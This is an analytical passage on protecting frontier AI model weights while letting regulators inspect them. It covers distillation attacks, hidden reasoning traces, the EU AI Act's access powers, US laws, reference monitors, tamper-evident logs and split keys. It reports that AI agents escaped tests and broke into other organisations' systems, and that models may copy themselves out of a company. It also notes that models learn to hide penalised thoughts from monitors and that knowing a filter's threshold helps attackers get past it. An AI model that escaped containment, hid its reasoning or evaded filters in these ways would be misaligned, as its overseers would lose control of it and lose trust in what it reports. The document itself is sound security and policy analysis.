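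The intruder may also be an AI system, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. They expect many of the defences against states to help against this threat too, though their first draft has no measures specific to it.

### Gradients, code and training records

Gradients save an attacker work. Suppose someone wants to fool an image classifier that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. The attacker would need about 150,000 queries to find out by trial and error how each number affects the result. One gradient calculation gives the same information and takes about as much computation as running the model a few times. Practical black-box attacks need fewer queries than trial and error, but they still have to estimate the gradient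 instead of calculating it directly.

An attacker with a private copy of the model can also search for an attack without the developer seeing anything until they use it. SL3 includes per-user query limits and monitoring for malicious queries, which can interrupt a search on the developer's servers but not one on the attacker's own machine. Gradients from a closed model are less useful to an attacker who can develop the attack on a similar open model.

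Code and training records mostly benefit rivals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to pass one on, so a limit on outgoing data is little help. A rival could also learn from training records which experiments failed and avoid repeating them.

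Attackers can also use company records. A list of the topics a developer left out of the training data would show where the model is likely to be weak. An attacker who knew the threshold at which a filter blocks requests would know how suspicious a request could be without being blocked. Thiergart adds that stolen methods could help an enemy plan better-informed sabotage.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for insights, modelled on those for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. The highest levels could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and conversation. Compartmentalisation conflicts with a thorough audit of a company, because auditors need to compare records from different teams and follow up whatever looks wrong. An auditor who can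 do that may gain a fuller picture than almost any employee has.

### Distillation without a break-in

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without getting into the developer's systems. In distillation, the rival asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but many forbid competitors to do it.

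Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, few enough for a single account to pass as a busy customer. Anthropic says the pattern became clear only when accounts were compared, because they sent many variations of the same prompt and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and timing.

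Besides collecting Claude's answers, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting data when a new Claude model came out, and it redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's version of events includes no replies from the accused companies, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind it. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, which rest on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports American restrictions on chip exports and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. Anthropic counts the exchanges but does not measure how much the rival models improved.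 Its September 2026 threat report again accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Reasoning traces make distillation easier. The answer to a mathematical problem may be one number, which gives a model in training very little to imitate. The trace contains the intermediate steps, perhaps including mistakes and corrections. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the original reasoning but can still be useful training material, so hiding the traces makes distillation harder but does not prevent it.

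### Reasoning traces hidden from users

Reasoning traces are also the clearest working example of selective inspectability. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it kept the raw traces private and showed users a summary written by a model. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, that the traces might let it monitor the model, for example for signs that it was manipulating the user. For this to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the traces to follow its content rules or please users, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the traces.

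Hiding raw traces from the public helps keep them useful to the overseer, which strengthens the monitoring argument. A company that publishes them has a reason to train away anything embarrassing, and OpenAI's later experiment with penalising bad thoughts suggests that the model would learn to hide those thoughts.

Anthropic's reports about its rivals also support the commercial argument. Anthropic now runs detectors for prompts meant to extract a model's reasoning for use as training data. Such detectors cannot protect an open model's reasoning, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it outputs.

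The main objection is that outside researchers lose access along with everyone else. They cannot check whether a summary leaves out something important, or look for signs of deception that the developer has missed or would rather not publish. This leaves the developer as the only judge of evidence about its own product. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its decision had disadvantages, but a summary does little to address this one.

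OpenAI could meet the objection without publishing the traces. A developer can show them to chosen outsiders, as OpenAI did for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators read them even for minor updates. An evaluator needs far fewer traces than someone distilling the model and can sign a contract not to train on them. The developer usually decides who counts as an overseer, which is the weak point of current practice.

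### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if the enemy obtained it. The modern form of his principle is that only the key needs to be secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this tradition to AI.

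Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy can help, since an attacker must first work out how a hidden system operates. But relying on it is dangerous, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and fewer well-meaning people can find it first if the design is secret. Security researchers therefore usually report a flaw privately, give the developer time to fix it and then publish. Hall and colleagues also note a caveat from the security expert Bruce Schneier, that open code is safer only if people study it and developers promptly fix what they find.

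AI models fit this tradition badly. A cipher consists of a method, which everyone can examine, and a key, which is short, random and easy to replace. A model's weights are both the mechanism that experts would need to examine and the secret that a thief wants, so publishing them for inspection gives the model away. The developer can't recover from a theft by changing a key. It can train a new model at great expense, but the thief still has a working copy of the old one. Flaws are also harder to fix, because the developer can update the model on its own servers but not the copies that other people hold.

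The principle still applies to the protections around the weights. A developer could publish how its encryption, approvals and egress limits work, and keep only the keys and the weights secret. RAND and the SL5 draft publicly describe such protections in some detail. Anthropic does this only in part, having removed passages from its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current defences. It shares the full version with all full-time employees. Removing the passages is reasonable as an extra precaution, but an attacker would need to win over only one of those employees to read them. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the defences would still work if the missing passages became public.

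Developers may have no better option than to keep some details of their filters and other safeguards against misuse secret. Thiergart and colleagues say that reliably detecting malicious inputs is an unsolved research problem and that the best current defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Following Kerckhoffs's advice would mean building a filter that works even when the attacker knows everything about it, but nobody yet knows how. Until someone does, showing a filter's details to a few evaluators is a sensible compromise between publishing them and letting nobody check them.

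### The case for open weights

Some developers avoid the problem by publishing their weights. Anyone can then study the activations, retrain the model or look for hidden behaviour without asking permission, and the developer cannot choose a friendly evaluator or stop an unwelcome investigation. Much of the research on inspecting models, including *AuditBench*, depends on published weights. Openness also lets people check a technology that makes decisions about them. Hall and colleagues consider this especially important when people cannot realistically opt out of the technology.

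A developer can publish a model's weights while withholding the training data, the code and its own test results, so open weights alone do not make the whole system inspectable. Hall and colleagues note that experts disagree about what "open source AI" means, and that some warn of "openwashing", in which developers claim the label without following the principles behind it. Research on an open model is also of limited use for understanding a closed one, which may have different faults.

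The main drawback of publishing a model is that it can't be undone. Everyone gets what they would otherwise have had to steal, including the ability to remove the safeguards. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. It suggests that developers decide whether to publish a model based on whether its risks justify controlling access. This test favours publishing models that could do little harm even without safeguards, and keeping closed those that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon.

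Keeping a model closed also becomes less valuable as open models catch up. If an open model will have the same dangerous ability in six months, guarding the closed one delays misuse by about six months. That delay could still be very valuable if others use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak, but it would not justify shutting out overseers indefinitely. Thiergart argues that security would matter even if a rival country had equally good models, because each side would have more reason to sabotage the other's. This is a reason to stop people from altering a model or its training data, which a developer must do whether or not it lets others read the weights.

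## Laws that compel inspection and laws that keep the results secret

A law can stop a developer from deciding who may examine its model and how much they may see. The European Union's AI Act does this more firmly than most laws, because it lets regulators demand access to a model under threat of a fine. It also requires regulators to keep much of what they learn secret.

### The procedure under the AI Act

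The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and another for AI systems in "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the potential for harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

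*Article 91* lets the European Commission begin by requesting the technical documentation that developers must keep and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they are complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The developer "shall supply the information requested". At this step, the Commission receives only documents and answers that the developer has written.

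Under *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In that case, the Commission does not have to request documents first. The Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

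Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine for these developers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. Developers can be fined for refusing access as well as for breaking the Act's other rules.

Unlike EU competition law, neither article lets officials arrive at a developer's offices unannounced. A request for access concerns a particular model and sets a deadline, so the developer has time to prepare. The Commission also cannot ask to evaluate a model it does not know exists.

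### Access on the same terms as employees

Article 92 leaves open whether "further appropriate technical means" include a model's weights. The Commission settled this in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which came into force in August. The Commission may now demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. Its access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". The developer must also remove technical constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation. On paper, this gives the Commission at least as much access as any outside evaluator has asked for.

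The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer. But without those logs, the developer might not notice someone using an evaluator's account to copy the weights. The regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols, but it does not require the Commission to keep its own logs instead.

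The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any ownership or staff they share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Independent evaluators are few, and many of the most experienced have worked for the companies they would be inspecting. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, which is probably sensible, but the Commission must decide how much past business should disqualify an expert. A developer may object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

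If the risk is urgent, the Commission may keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. This gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, since a delayed release could cost them more than a fine.

### Source code in high-risk systems

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. *Article 74* of the EU AI Act gives them "full access" to the documentation and to the data that developers used for training and testing, as far as their tasks require it. To get source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to check whether the system complies with the Act. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

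These conditions protect developers from routine demands for their code, but code may not be what most needs protecting. A neural network's answers depend mostly on its weights, which Article 74 does not mention. An authority could meet both conditions, obtain the code, and learn only how the developer trained and ran the system.

The power will matter little for some time. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a recent amendment postponed the duties that the authorities would be checking. These duties now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and from August 2028 for products such as medical devices and toys.

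### The duty of secrecy

Article 78 of the Act requires officials and experts to keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's text of *Recital 167*, which explains the duty, lists interests it should protect, including trade secrets, intellectual property, national security and "the effective implementation of this Regulation". Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must protect it against intruders and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 doesn't entitle a developer to refuse a valid request, because it mainly governs what officials do with the information once they have it.

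An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this arrangement favours companies, because regulators must meet a strict and undefined test before disclosing anything, while a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming secrecy. The first claim is mistaken, since Article 78 applies the "strictly necessary" test to what authorities request, not to what they publish. But a developer might still use the test to contest each item the Commission requests.

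The implementing regulation partly addresses the second complaint. Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify its secrecy claim for each document or part of a document. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It may also disclose a genuine secret where there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company at least a week to object. These rules do not cover the evaluation that comes before such proceedings.

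The regulation also covers cases in which the Commission's evidence against one developer includes a rival's confidential documents. The accused developer needs to see the evidence to defend itself, but its engineers might learn something useful from it. The Commission therefore shows the full documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who are barred from sharing them with the developer. In exceptional cases it can withhold documents even from them.

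According to Margoni and King (2026), the Act gives sensitive information to small audiences in confidence and makes information essential to public accountability available to everyone. For example, developers must publish a summary of their training data, while regulators can see fuller records. Margoni and King also note that Article 78 is subject to the public-interest limits in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which allows a person to reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct if they do so to protect the public interest. An official who found a serious cover-up would therefore have some legal protection for revealing it, though they might have to defend the decision in court.

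### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test and secure them, but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for evaluators and found none suitable. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, reasoning traces and a version of the model with few safeguards, but the developer should weigh the security risks of providing these. Developers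 therefore have considerable discretion, which is why Charnock and colleagues tried to define what "appropriate" access should include.

Signatories to the code agree to protect their models against disloyal insiders and outside attackers other than states. The measures include encrypting the weights, recording everywhere they are stored, restricting which people and software can access them, and having outsiders test the defences. This standard is closer to RAND's SL3 than to the levels meant to stop governments. Models are exempt if the weights of a more capable model are already public, which makes sense because a thief could download that model instead.

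The AI Office is still working out who counts as a suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence. Without a check on independence, a developer could formally satisfy the code by hiring an evaluator that depends on the developer for money.

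### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents companies that the Act covers.

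Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models and questions on copyright to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out external evaluations.

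The safety questions covered both model security and outside evaluation. According to Nemko Digital's summary of a press report, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but the Commission can fine it for a false answer. Article 91, which governs models, does not give companies the option to decline.

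A second round of questions concerned the incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both also voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

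The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them occurred in Europe and which models caused them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

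Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A request for information under Article 91 can obtain only what the company already knows, however large the fine for lying. To find out more, the Commission would have to examine the models or logs itself.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that some experts therefore think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official argued that it can if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The official's reading seems reasonable, since a test that reaches another company's live systems has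 become a real-world event. But if a court disagreed, the Commission would have little power over models while developers test their most dangerous abilities.

By late November 2026 the Commission had publicly used only requests for information, and had not announced an Article 92 evaluation. Uuk reports that several organisations and researchers signed an open letter urging EU leaders to support the later steps, from evaluations to fines and removing a model from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, for example about their use of computing power.

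That would take skilled staff. In June, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The European Commission says it can supplement them with outside experts, including the scientific panel, whose members have signed declarations of confidentiality.

### American laws and promises

American laws mostly require developers to provide documents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to a state office within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue a developer that makes false statements. The act does not give the state a right to examine a model's weights or activations.

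Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit can reveal more than a published safety plan, because an outsider can compare the plan with the company's records. But a duty to undergo an audit doesn't give anyone a right to see a model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes audit levels that range from black-box to white-box access, and unless a law specifies the access, the company and its auditor have to negotiate it.

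Two California bills would set rules for those who inspect AI systems. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A developer might open its model to such a body to get this defence, but neither bill would let a regulator require it to.

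The most demanding federal proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy an advanced system unless they complied. In one respect this is riskier than the EU's right of access, which lets the Commission examine weights on the developer's own machines. If the department took delivery of the weights, there would be a second copy for thieves to target.

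The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though its supporters could reintroduce it. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres.

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might see a great deal under the Accord, but only with the company's permission.

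### Trade secrets and trade agreements

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A closed model's weights easily meet this description. The law mainly protects them against theft and breaches of confidence, so it doesn't generally stop a regulator from demanding them under another law. The EU's trade-secrets directive explicitly leaves such demands in place. But publishing the weights would end their secrecy and destroy much of their value.

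In the United States, the government may have to compensate a company if it reveals the company's trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company objected to the use and disclosure of data it had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government could owe compensation for revealing data after promising confidentiality, but not for revealing data that the company submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. A legislature that wants to publish part of an AI inspection should therefore say so before companies submit any data.

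Trade agreements impose a different restriction. Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government may not demand access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The purpose is to stop a country from making foreign companies give up their technology in exchange for access to its market.

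Under an exception in the article, regulators and courts may require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore demand an American developer's code after an accident. A Canadian law requiring every foreign developer to submit its code before release would be much harder to defend, because the examination would be routine and a condition of sale. The article doesn't restrict what the United States may demand from its own companies.

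The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a similar ban in Article 14.17. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A member may require changes to source code so that the software complies with its laws, but unlike the USMCA, the article has no express exception for investigations. A regulator that wanted the code of a popular chatbot might have to argue that it was investigating a breach rather than setting a condition of sale, or rely on the agreement's general exceptions. The United States is not a member, so the article does not directly protect software owned by American companies.

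These clauses obstruct AI oversight less than they may appear to. Neither agreement binds the EU. Both concern source code, which people write, while weights come from training. Calling the weights part of an "algorithm expressed in that source code", as a developer could, stretches the words, since the code can exist before the weights do. The clauses are more likely to block access to training code and safety filters. Even there, the USMCA permits a confidential look at a particular system, which is what an overseer most often needs.

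### Whether the public should see the results

Laws that keep inspections confidential protect secrets from thieves and rivals, but they can also protect companies and officials from criticism. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, make this objection to an early draft of the AI Act. They distinguish between disclosure, which lets people see the original material, and communication, in which the holder explains it to them. The holder controls the explanation, and outsiders cannot check it. Busuioc and colleagues argue that the draft relied on explanations and placed the rest under professional secrecy, which lets insiders see it but not outsiders.

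Busuioc and colleagues' main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people from migrant backgrounds. Families went bankrupt and suffered lasting damage to their mental health, and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Busuioc and colleagues accept that few citizens would understand raw records, but say journalists, lawyers and researchers can study them on the public's behalf and warn of problems.

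The same objection applies to tests of frontier models, and opponents of heavy regulation raise it too. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for testing frontier models. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use or who gets early access to the models. People may suspect favouritism or a flaw that the testers chose to ignore when the government approves a model, and a political grudge when it rejects one.

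Testers working in secret may still find a dangerous fault and persuade the developer to fix it before release. Londoño therefore goes too far when he concludes that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than no framework. But he is right that secret tests do little to justify public trust, because people who cannot see the criteria cannot tell a demanding test from a formality.

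Defenders of confidentiality can reply that publishing some findings would do harm. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixes them, and perhaps afterwards if other models share the weakness. A full account of a model's design would help rivals. Companies would also volunteer less information if they expected it to become public. Londoño agrees that evaluations should not publish information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he wants specific restrictions on such material instead of secrecy about the whole process.

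His approach is better than either full secrecy or full disclosure, because most of what the public needs to know would not help an attacker. An overseer could publish who did the testing, what access they had, which criteria they applied and whether the model passed, while withholding the weights and any working attack. The Dutch case is a reason to disclose more, since people cannot challenge a decision about their own benefits without seeing the data behind it. There is reason to disclose less about tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

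Somebody must still decide what to withhold, and a developer may call a finding dangerous when it is only embarrassing. The AI Office has begun to consider this problem for evaluators who work inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and for how long. It also asks whether reports should state what is missing and whether the missing material affects the conclusions. That statement would be most useful if the evaluator wrote it, because a reader could then tell when a reassuring summary left out a worrying result.

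## Permissions, split keys and logs for inspectors

An inspector with a legal right to examine a model still needs access to it through the developer's computers. Those computers receive the inspector's request as a message from an account, and a thief with the inspector's password could send the same message. The developer therefore needs software that checks every request, a way to stop any one person from overriding that software, and a record of what people did.

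### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out the basic design in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, a component that sits between files and the people and programs requesting them. It checks each request against a table of permissions, allows or refuses it, and records the attempt.

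A reference monitor has to meet three conditions. It must check every request, because one route around it makes the rest of the checking pointless. The people it controls must not be able to alter it, its table or its records. It must also be small enough for reviewers to examine completely. The software that trains and runs a large model is far too big for that, so the developer has to put access decisions in a small separate program. Even then, an engineer might leave a backup of the weights on a server that the program doesn't cover.

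Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out principles for designing such protections. One is least privilege, giving each person and program only the permissions the job requires. Another is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key. Organisations apply the same idea to staff as separation of duties, so that nobody can both request access and approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why no method reliably produces a secure system. It must prevent all unauthorised actions, but testers can only confirm that the right people get in, not try every way that the wrong people might.

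### One request for one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves during training. An inspector at a regulator who suspects that a model learned halfway through training to recognise tests might want to run a probe on a checkpoint from that time.

The inspector files a request that names the checkpoint, the probe, the purpose and a two-day period. An official who is not working on the case confirms that the law allows the request. A security officer at the developer reads the probe's code and confirms that it can't copy out the weights. The probe runs only if both approve. If the security officer could refuse for any reason, the developer could again choose which inspections happen, so a refusal should go to an independent person who must decide quickly.

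After both approvals, a server issues a digitally signed pass, called a credential. It names the inspector, the checkpoint and the probe, and permits running but not copying. It expires after eight hours, so a stolen pass soon stops working even if nobody notices the theft. On the second day, the server issues a new pass if the approvals still stand. The inspector also needs a physical security key to use the pass, so a stolen password is not enough. The unauthorised group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 used a contractor's access, and a pass limited to the contractor's current task might have stopped them.

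When the inspector starts the probe, the reference monitor checks that the pass is genuine, that it has not expired, and that it covers this probe and this checkpoint. The probe then runs where the weights are, and the inspector receives only the result. If the inspector then wants to see the next checkpoint too, the monitor blocks access until someone approves a new request. This is the main drawback of least privilege, because investigators often don't know what they need until they have started. The approvers could reduce the need for new requests by allowing a range of checkpoints at the start and recording each one the inspector opens.

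The procedure also lets the developer learn from the request what the inspector suspects. If the model is still in training, the developer could use this warning to fix the problem or to hide it.

These checks establish only that a request is allowed, so the regulator has to screen its staff for honesty separately. The checks also depend on the right software running on the machine, which hardware attestation can help confirm.

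### Logs that nobody can quietly change

The reference monitor logs every request, including the ones it refuses. An administrator who stole the weights would want to delete the entry recording the theft. With an ordinary log this is easy, since whoever runs the machine can usually edit its files.

A tamper-evident log prevents silent editing by linking the entries. The software computes a fingerprint of each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

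*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, fingerprint 500 and all later fingerprints no longer match.

An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints in moments. The developer therefore has to send the latest one to outsiders, for example to the regulator and an auditor every ten minutes. It takes up only about 32 bytes and commits the developer to everything in the log so far. To change an old entry without anyone noticing, the administrator would have to change the outsiders' copies too. Entries added since the last fingerprint was sent can still be changed unnoticed until the next one goes out.

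The software can also combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left. In a log of a million entries this takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. The developer can then prove that an entry belongs to the log by showing that entry and about 20 fingerprints. A regulator could check the records of one inspection this way without seeing the records of any other.

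These protections don't help if an event was never logged. A thief who copied a backup stored outside the reference monitor would leave no entry. The log also only detects tampering, and the weights may already have been stolen by the time anyone compares the fingerprints.

### A key that needs three holders

An intruder who takes over the reference monitor can approve any request. The developer can add another barrier by encrypting the checkpoint, so that nobody can use it without a key. But a single keyholder could steal or lose the key, and giving copies to five people gives a thief five chances to steal it.

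Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, avoids this choice. The developer splits the key into five shares so that any three holders can rebuild it, while two holders together learn nothing about it.

Shamir's method hides the key in a curve. Take the number 7 as the key, and use arithmetic in which only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The developer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms

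*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

The holders receive *f*(1) to *f*(5), which are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. The key is *f*(0), which nobody receives. Three points fix a curve of this kind, and for the first three holders the algebra reduces to

key = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26

Adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. If only the first two holders cooperate, they know the key is −27 plus a share they don't have. That share could be any of 11 numbers, and each would give a different key, so all 11 keys remain equally likely. Real keys are numbers of up to 78 digits, but the method is the same.

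Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. The chance that the attacker gets at least three shares is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If every holder had the full key, the attacker would need only one holder, and the chance of success would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Splitting the key also makes lawful access to the checkpoint easier than with a single holder. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, at least three are available 99.1% of the time.

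These figures leave out the software that all five holders use to store and combine their shares. If that software has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that exposes the key, the chance of wrongful opening becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.9988, or about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the software.

| Holders needed, out of five | Wrongful opening | Wrongful opening with a 2% shared flaw | Lawful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
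| 1 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 59.0% |

Requiring a fourth holder would barely reduce the risk and would make lawful opening fail about one time in 12. It would be better to have different teams write the holders' software, or to spend the money on checking that software.

The holders may not be independent either. If all five work for one company, an order from its chief executive might be enough to open the checkpoint. The choice of holders also determines who can obstruct an inspection. A developer with three of the five shares could open the checkpoint alone and stop anyone else from opening it. With two shares, it could do neither. A sensible division would give two shares to the developer, two to the regulator and one to an independent body, so that neither the developer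 nor the regulator could open the checkpoint alone.

Split keys are best for files that people seldom open, such as old checkpoints, unreleased models and archives of reasoning traces. A model in daily use has to be unencrypted in the memory of many chips, or at least ready for them to decrypt, and its developer can't assemble three key holders every time a server restarts. Even a stored checkpoint is vulnerable when it is decrypted. Some schemes let each holder do part of the decryption so that the complete key never exists in one place, but the decrypted weights still end up in one place.

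### The Clipper chip

Governments have often wanted communications that are closed to everyone except authorised listeners. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to give half of it to a standards agency and half to the Treasury. Police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and listen. Having somebody else keep a key for use when the law allows is called key escrow.

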